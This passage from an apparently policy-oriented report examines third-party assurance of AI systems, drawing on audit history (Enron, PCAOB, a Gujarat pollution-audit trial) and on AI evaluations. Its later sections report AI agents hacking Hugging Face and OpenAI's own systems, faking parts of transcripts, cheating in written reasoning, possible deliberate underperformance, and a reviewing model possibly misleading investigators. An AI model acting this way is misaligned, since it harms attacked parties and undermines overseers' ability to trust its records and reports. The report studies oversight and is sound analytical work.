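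If the accounts are fair, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion means they are wrong in ways so serious and widespread that readers shouldn't rely on them. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to decide, they must disclaim any opinion.

The auditor can't change the accounts or stop the company from trading. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts with an adverse opinion. The company may then be unable to raise money, its lenders may demand repayment, and its stock exchange may remove its shares. Most companies correct their accounts to avoid this, so adverse opinions on listed companies' annual accounts are very rare. The threat of an adverse opinion influences companies mainly in private,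 while they are still arguing with the auditor about the numbers.

A company could try to find a more agreeable auditor. American rules make this embarrassing, because a listed company must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, along with any recent disagreements. The former auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An auditor who finds illegal conduct that the board won't deal with may have to report it to the SEC.

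These powers didn't prevent the collapse of Enron, an energy company that used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the accounts unqualified opinions year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. The partners in charge of the audit overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt within a month.

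Andersen had also destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it soon stopped auditing listed companies, which left four of the world's five largest accounting firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

At the time, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen's auditing a favourable review shortly after Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints. Congress also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A levy on listed companies and brokers, not on the accounting firms, pays for most of the PCAOB's work.

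### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors review the files from a selection of each firm's audits. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing listed companies. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In March 2026 it published the criticisms from one report for this reason.

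A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The auditor might have approved correct figures without checking them properly. Even so, deficiency rates have been high for such an old profession. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often choose riskier audits, so these rates don't apply to audits in general.

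The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have done better, but their results have changed sharply from year to year. Inspectors found 12% of the audits they reviewed at the four firms deficient in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Ho and Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). In 2025, Deloitte and EY were each at about 5%, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. Inspectors found 18 of 64 EY audits deficient in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025.

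CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds of EY's improvement by chance at 1 in 6,000, and of the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. Something must have changed, but it could have been the audits or the inspections. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, sees the results as a sign of meaningful progress.

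There are reasons to doubt the inspections. The PCAOB's chair left in July 2025, and the Trump administration has since replaced its leadership and cut its budget (Ellis, 2026, *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*). Enforcement also slowed. The PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair left and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

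But inspectors still found deficiencies in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms that they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The big firms' deficiency rate had also begun to fall in 2024, before the change of leadership, so part of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, the PCAOB could ask inspectors who don't know the original findings to review a sample of the 2025 files using the 2023 approach.

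### Patterns across the four sectors

| | Medical devices | Ships | Railways | Company accounts (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How assurers show competence | Designation by a national authority after a joint assessment | Recognition by the European Commission, for work on behalf of EU governments | Accreditation or recognition against an inspection standard | Professional exams and licences; the firm registers with the PCAOB |
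| Who pays | The manufacturer | The shipowner or shipbuilder | The proposer of the change | The audited company |
| What they can refuse | A certificate, without which the device can't go on sale | Class, without which a ship can hardly trade | Nothing; they report their conclusions | A clean opinion, without which a listed company may lose its access to investors |
| Who watches them | National authorities, with experts from the Commission and other countries | The Commission, the European Maritime Safety Agency and port inspectors | Accreditation or recognition bodies | The PCAOB, under the SEC |

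In all four sectors, the company being checked normally pays the assurer. The reforms after PIP, the *Erika* and Enron did not end this. Legislators instead tried to limit the damage by restricting companies from changing assurers to avoid bad news, limiting other business between companies and their assurers, and tightening public supervision. Researchers have also run experiments on who should pay the auditor.

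The assurers in the PIP, *Erika* and Enron cases had powers they didn't use, and stronger ones would have made little difference. TÜV Rheinland could have visited PIP without warning, RINA could have suspended the *Erika*'s class, and Andersen could have refused to approve Enron's accounts. RINA's surveyor and Andersen's expert had even noticed signs of trouble. An AI law that gives assurers new powers will need to specify when they must use them, and somebody will have to check that they do.

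Close supervision of the assurers began only after scandals or disasters, with the joint assessments of notified bodies, the stricter EU rules for classification societies and the PCAOB. Inspectors in the first joint assessments found faults in every notified body they examined, which suggests that many assurers had been working below the required standard unnoticed for years. Patients could tell very little about the quality of a notified body from its designation alone.

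Supervisors also need evidence from outside the assurer's files. Doctors' reports of ruptured implants exposed PIP, and port inspections show which societies' ships have dangerous faults. The PCAOB relies more on reading audit files, which is one reason outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 results reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. Supervisors of AI assurers could compare their findings with incident reports, at least for failures that are fairly frequent and visible.

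## Can assurers be competent enough, and how would anyone know?

Europe's notified bodies for medical devices had years of practice but still fell short when inspectors examined them jointly. AI assurers have had much less practice, and the systems they assess change faster. People who want assurers only to report often doubt that assurers know enough to do more. The case for certificates and licensed verifiers, however, depends on there being enough competent assurers and on an authority being able to tell them from the rest.

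### What an assurer needs to know

The table breaks the job into six kinds of competence and gives an example of each for the recruitment tool and the frontier model.

| Competence | Recruitment tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and measurement | Compare how often the tool passes each group, and how well it picks good candidates | Find out what the model can do when somebody tries hard to make it |
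| Security | Check whether an applicant can trick the tool or see other people's data | Judge whether attackers could steal the model or get round its safeguards |
| Field of use | Know what recruiters do with the tool's scores | Know whether the model's advice on a pathogen would work in a laboratory |
| Law and standards | Turn discrimination law into something a tester can measure | Turn the AI Act and the developer's own safety framework into specific checks |
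| Audit method | Confirm that the company uses the version tested | Trace the developer's claims back to its records and staff |
| Judgement about weak evidence | Decide whether missing data on ethnicity rules out a conclusion | Decide how much a failure to find danger is worth |

Even the simplest measurement takes some care. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of hiring tools, prescribes a measure called the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A gap that size could easily be chance with 50 applicants of each sex, but almost certainly isn't with 5,000 of each.

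An auditor also has to know that the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 but be useless to the employer. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. One complained that the New York law ignores accuracy. Others still thought the law was a useful step because it gets companies used to audits.

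A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its answers also depend on how the question is worded, so an auditor has to ask in many ways before concluding that the model can't do something. The skills also go out of date quickly. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

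The interviewees said assurers need technical knowledge, knowledge of law and policy, and risk management skills. They doubted that anyone could be expert in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a team of generalists. Risk management includes knowing the line between helping a client prepare for an audit and auditing that client, which even an excellent programmer may never have had to consider.

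The specialists also have to understand one another. If a lawyer can't explain a legal test to a statistician, the statistician will precisely measure the wrong thing. One published method for auditing radiology software has a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case that the AI got wrong. The data scientist can find the errors but needs the radiologist to identify which of them would have hurt a patient.

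### Who does the work today

Such teams are expensive, and most British assurers are small. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain and employed 12,572 people, an average of 24 each. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, although an earlier government study had found just 17. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 had other lines of business, and 33 had adopted AI and did assurance in-house.

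The specialists and the developers together employed 96% of the workforce. The figures come from an economic analysis that counted jobs and did not measure skill. DSIT points out that developers may lack the legal, ethical and sociological expertise that good assurance needs.

Customers aren't well placed to judge that skill either, because a buyer who isn't familiar with a method is unlikely to notice when an assurer uses it badly. In a separate survey of 1,347 business leaders for the same study, 94% were familiar with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming.

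In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem among organisations that handle much greater risks. They reviewed government guidance and conducted 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. One intelligence organisation did nearly all its assurance in-house because it had the staff. Defence officials called outside help critical because they lacked the skills and resources to do everything themselves. The police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

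Organisations without their own experts depend most on outside assurers and are probably the worst at choosing them. Karner and colleagues found that skills gaps limit the supply of assurers, and they recommend schemes to certify assurers.

### Certificates, registers and accreditation

Individuals can already train and be certified as AI auditors through BABL AI and ForHumanity, or take a qualification in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. A certificate is evidence that its holder knew the syllabus when they took the exam, but customers may struggle to tell whether the syllabus fits the job. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that "it's hard to know which".

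Experienced evaluators may see no reason to sit an exam, and if they don't, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. A general certificate could also make its holders overconfident. They might, for example, approve a hospital's AI system without knowing the rules and dangers of medicine. Groves and colleagues suggest separate tracks for different specialisms, and one of their interviewees proposed different levels for newcomers and experienced staff. Most interviewees wanted government or a national accreditation scheme to back certification, but many thought their own organisation was the best one to run it.

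A register gives customers a list to consult and lets whoever runs it remove bad assurers. In December 2026 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, opened applications for a voluntary public register of firms that provide sustainability assurance (Umesh, 2026, *FRC launches applications for sustainability assurance list*). A similar register could be set up for AI assurance. The value of a listing depends on how hard it is to get and whether anyone investigates complaints. If the register is voluntary, a firm removed from it can carry on working.

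An accreditor can watch a firm at work and might notice that an auditor accepts vague answers, which an exam wouldn't reveal. In 2025 UKAS was observing certifiers of AI management systems in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September that year, seven certifiers were close to completing the process, including BSI and the American firm Schellman, and 12 more were applying.

Since 2025, bodies that certify AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adds to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for setting specific competence criteria. ISO/IEC's final draft has clauses on technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, the use of outside experts, and conflicts of interest. A binding annex on audit time should make it harder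 for certifiers to win clients by offering quick audits.

A customer who sees an accredited certificate therefore has good reason to think the certifier can audit a management system, but still learns little about how the AI behaves. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the certificate, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". The maker of the recruitment tool could earn a certificate from an excellent certifier and still sell software that rejects good applicants because of where they live.

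Certifying products comes closer to assessing the behaviour customers care about. In October 2026 BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management, according to Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. But a performance test supports conclusions only about the version and tasks tested, so a model that summarises contracts well may still give dangerous medical advice.

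Peer review brings in people who understand the work. A rival evaluator might spot a badly designed test that a general inspector would miss. But reviewers may be lenient because they will need a good review themselves, and in a field as small as frontier evaluation they probably know the people they are reviewing. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review shortly after Enron went bankrupt. Assessors can use ISO/IEC 42006 for peer assessment as well as accreditation, and its fixed criteria might make it a little harder to overlook a colleague's mistakes.

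All these methods, and the legal tests for notified bodies and licensed verifiers, concentrate on qualifications, procedures and samples of work. A firm could do well on all of them and still miss most of the faults in a system.

### What published audits and a trial reveal

An AI system can fail even when each part passes its own test, for example if a hospital's records software sends data to a diagnostic model in the wrong format. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that check how the parts work together. They started with 4,259 documents from six databases and their own collection, and found 58 that qualified.

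About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, they contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from fairness to compatibility. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", usually without specifying the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing. Some claimed more than they had tested. One study set out to audit whole systems for diagnosing skin cancer, but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

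If the people who write about audits don't specify what an auditor should know, certifiers will find it hard to write an exam. But Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so their review is better evidence about research than about what commercial assurers do now.

Kim and colleagues tried out an assurance process on two real systems. The assurer interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assurer then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how people did the work and for its results. The final report gives one of four overall verdicts, the lowest being that the assurer had too little access to judge.

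One of the systems tagged business documents at a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four people there and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. The developers hadn't consulted its intended users properly, and one team member spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One of them used the tool but had no way of finding out what happened to people as a result.

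A good interviewer who knew what to ask could find these problems without inspecting a neural network, which suggests that some of the competence AI assurance needs already exists in other professions. Interviewing also takes skill. One user of the housing tool struggled with the questions and thought that people in need of housing might not understand them at all.

The trial left technical competence largely untested. The researchers didn't examine the data, the models' performance or the documentation. The two who applied the process were on the team that designed it, and one of the systems had already been shut down.

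Six outside experts who commented on the process after a ten-minute presentation disagreed about how often assurers would make mistakes. Two weren't worried, and one of them thought assurers' expertise would let them recover from any error. Three others expected errors, for example because assurers have different skills or judge the same evidence differently, and one warned that the consequences could be "quite severe". The trial can't settle this disagreement because no second team graded the same systems.

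### Can anyone measure what frontier models can do?

A well-trained assurer still needs tests that work. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

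One difficulty is cost, because METR needs skilled people to do each task before it can rate a model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost for 50 new tasks that take 32 hours each. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of devising the tasks. If models keep improving at the present rate, the tasks could be too easy for them within months.

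Many important abilities also can't be scored automatically. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a research question is promising. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Assurers who constantly need new tests can't yet leave AI to design them.

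*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models correctly but don't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 60% to 65% might make almost no practical difference or a huge one. An assurer deciding whether a model has become dangerous needs more than a ranking, and more money wouldn't solve this problem.

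Assurers can remain uncertain even with deep access. In autumn 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It saw a good deal of confidential evidence, but much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

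The sceptics have a strong case for frontier models. Auditors can't learn a reliable method for a professional exam if nobody has invented one, and an accreditor can't check that a firm follows it. The argument is weaker for the recruitment tool. Groves and colleagues found that methods for auditing ordinary predictive systems are reasonably well established. A bad audit of such a tool is therefore more likely to result from the auditor's lack of skill than from a lack of reliable methods.

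### Checking the developer's work

An assurer can do useful work without measuring everything a model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR ran its own tests and sent the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI review the model's written reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

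An assurer can use records to check many of a developer's claims, including whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether it left out unfavourable results. Auditors in other fields have long done this kind of checking. An assurer can also criticise an argument without having a better test. If a developer concludes that a model can't help with a biological weapon because it failed a quiz, a competent biologist can explain why that result is weak evidence.

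This answers part of the sceptics' case by showing that assurers can catch false claims and bad reasoning. But a developer may describe its tests honestly and reason carefully about a model that is dangerous in a way nobody has thought to test. METR's checklist also relied on OpenAI's own answers, and METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models advanced. An honest assurer who found everything in order would have to report that the developer had kept its promises, but that nobody knew how much risk remained.

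### Giving several assurers the same system

An experiment could settle much of this. An organiser would give several teams the same system, access and number of days, and keep them apart until all had reported. Organisers already test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending each one the same sample and comparing the results.

The organiser should also plant some faults. In the recruitment tool, these might be a hidden penalty for certain postcodes, a set of test results from an older version, and a forged approval. The organiser could then count how many faults each team found and how many false alarms it raised. Otherwise the experiment would show only whether the teams agreed, and all five could agree that a biased tool was fair. If every team found a different half of the faults, buyers would learn that one audit isn't enough. If the teams found the same faults but reached opposite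 verdicts, the problem would probably lie more with the standards than with the assurers.

The same experiment could test credentials by including some teams that hold certificates or come from accredited firms and some that don't. If the accredited teams found no more faults than the rest, governments would have little reason to rely on accreditation when deciding who may check AI.

Frontier models are harder to use in this way because nobody has a full list of their faults. An organiser could train a model to pursue a concealed aim, or to deliberately do badly on certain tests, and see which teams noticed. Success would be encouraging, but an aim that developed by accident during training might be harder to find than a planted one.

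Kim and colleagues suggest a randomised study to test whether assurance improves AI systems. It would follow organisations for several years as they act on assurers' recommendations. That could work well for hiring or housing tools, but developers would probably replace a frontier model several times before the study ended.

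## What money, time and access do assurers need to stay independent?

A competent assurer can still produce a useless report if the developer withholds important records, allows only a few days for the work, or would hire somebody else after a bad verdict. Most assurers of AI depend on the developer for money, access, or both. Supporters of notified bodies and licensed verifiers think rules can control this dependence. Sceptics doubt that anyone can trust an assurer that relies on the developer for both payment and access.

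### What an assurer of a frontier model needs

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define what is sufficient. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce of evaluators, developers and security specialists to find common terms. Google supported the project. In the taskforce's report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe three levels of access to a model. (These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how thorough an audit is.)

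| Level | What the assurer gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Finding some faults and weak safeguards |
| AL2, grey-box | Also the model's raw reasoning, the probabilities behind its words, evaluation results, and the ability to retrain it on new examples | Bringing out abilities that ordinary questions miss |
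| AL3, white-box | Also the weights, internal activity, training data and the developer's own findings | Probably the most accurate judgement of risk |

A model that refuses to design a virus may still be able to design one. An assurer who can retrain the model to stop refusing has a better chance of finding out.

An assurer needs internal documents and interviews with staff to find out whether managers ignored a warning about a model, because even full access to the model won't reveal this. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing facts, for instance by testing a model, and judging existing evidence. These jobs may need quite different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should always do both. An assurer who only judges evidence needs less computing power but relies more on what the company hands over.

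Time is often the scarcest resource. METR estimates that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Letting assurers in without leaking secrets

Developers have some reason to be careful about giving assurers access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks. An attacker might steal a model, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Someone with deep access might tamper with the model, and even very little access might be enough to find a way past its safeguards. An assurer might expose files by accident, someone might steal the assurer's password, or an account might stay open after the work has ended.

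Outside access has led to at least one serious leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. But most of the taskforce's examples don't involve evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also point out that black-box access carries risk, since a competitor can train an imitation on enough of a model's answers.

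The taskforce recommends fitting the protection to the job instead of restricting everyone. An assurer would get the least access the work requires, for a fixed period, and both sides would plan as if an intruder had already got in. Someone studying whether a model can tell when it is being tested might, for example, examine its internal activity on a computer in a secure room at the developer's office, with no means of copying the weights. This protects the developer's secrets but gives the developer control of the room, the computer and the record of the assurer's work. The European Commission can forbid the developer to keep such a record, but a private assurer has to negotiate over it.

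### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent a total of six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

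At first, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after the extra visits, so the report would have been much weaker if the reviewers had only had the two days originally planned.

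The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, which left out the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything.

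An assurer that takes no fee from a company can still have a reason to soften its criticism. METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But it says its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Buck says Redwood is less exposed to this pressure because it could survive without official relationships with developers.

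Assurers sometimes make concessions to get access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. According to Buck, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies. This probably encouraged them to share more, but it means readers can't tell which company is the most dangerous.

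An assurer must also decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. If the assurer makes a best guess, a company with bad practices benefits from concealing them. If the assurer marks the company down for secrecy, the company can say the assurer doesn't know what is going on. Buck recalls that the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

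### Four ways to pay

In the most common arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the assurer. This costs the public nothing and lets the fee reflect the amount of work. But even if the fee can't depend on the result, the developer can choose a more lenient assurer next time.

A levy makes every developer pay into a common budget, whether or not it likes the results. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors in the United States, gets most of its money from a similar levy. A single company can't punish a body funded this way by withholding business, though an industry can lobby for a smaller levy. A levy also does little to protect independence if each company can still choose its own assurer.

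A pooled fund can solve that problem if whoever runs it also assigns an assurer to each developer. The money could come from a levy or from the government. Developers could no longer shop around for an assurer, but they might be assigned one who doesn't understand their systems, and whoever runs the fund would need protection from lobbying.

Governments can also employ assurers directly. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, so publicly funded evaluation is possible on a useful scale. But ministers can cut a public evaluator's budget.

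### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a pooled fund, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At most plants, that was less than the cost of taking all the measurements, so auditors were probably skipping some.

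The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a typical audit and leave a small profit.
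- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these "back-checks" earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. Many of the false readings were just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

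Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so they had already been competent enough to report the truth.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in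 fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

The trial couldn't separate the effects of assignment, flat fees and back-checks, because plants in the new system got all three. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped too. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant. They had raised the money for the fund themselves, so the trial didn't test whether plants would accept a levy. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have started to collude.

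### What carries over to AI

A government could try much the same system with recruitment tools, assigning auditors from a register, paying them a fixed fee and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. Recruitment tools suit this system because there are many of them and a second team can recalculate selection rates from the same data.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models. There are so few developers and capable assurers that there wouldn't be much choice, and a new assurer would spend a long time learning how a company works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time.

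Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an assurer's tests, would be harder still. The second team could repeat a test of a model's hacking skills, but it couldn't reliably check a finding about the model's hidden aims, because there is no reliable way to measure those yet. If assurers' bonuses depended on agreeing with the second team, they might give the answer they expected that team to give. It would be safer to reward them for finding faults that an organiser had planted.

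The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on bad results. If a developer faced no consequences after a damning audit, more honest auditors might not make its models any safer. Gujarat's auditors could also collect their own samples from the pipe or chimney, whereas an assurer of a frontier model, whoever pays it, often has to work with evidence that the developer has collected.

### Separate companies, shared tools

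Paying assurers differently wouldn't solve that last problem. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading the independence of an audit of AI agents instead of declaring the auditor independent or not. They give separate grades, from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, what technical base it uses and how far its evidence can be trusted. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

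For control, a self-review gets 0, a review by another team in the same company gets 1, and a review by a separate firm that the company pays gets 2. The top grade requires that someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

The grade for the technical base (the "substrate" in the title) applies when auditors use AI themselves. It falls if their AI shares components with the system under audit, such as the underlying model or its tools, because the two may then miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For example, if each misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. Adding more copies helps very little, since ten AI auditors with that correlation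 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

For evidence, an agent's own account of what it did scores 0. Logs that the developer controls score 1, because the developer could change them. Records score 2 if an outsider holds a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes, and 3 if secure hardware also shows that nobody fabricated them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second agent and the developer's logs would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They used a mathematical model with assumed values, not data from real audits, so the figure is best read as a warning that shared weaknesses could cause a team to miss many faults.

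METR is a separate organisation and took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, but its three investigators had far too much text to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and METR estimates that the agents had faked small parts of about 7% of them. The fakes METR found were obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones.

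On the proposed scale, the investigation might get 2 for control, but 0 for the technical base of its AI analysis and at most 1 for evidence. Its overall grade would be 0, the same as a company's review of itself. That seems too harsh, because the investigators checked some findings by hand and told the public much that it hadn't known. The separate grades are more useful because they show what to fix. For example, METR could have used another developer's model, though sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor would have created a new security problem. Running a downloadable model on METR's own computers might have avoided that problem.

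Even genuine records can mislead if they cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state whether each important record is complete, where it came from and what it leaves out. METR did much of this, estimating, for example, that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

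Assurers also need staff who will tell them what the records mean and what is missing. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people after an internal investigation, and that some of the sensitive information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. All three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety.

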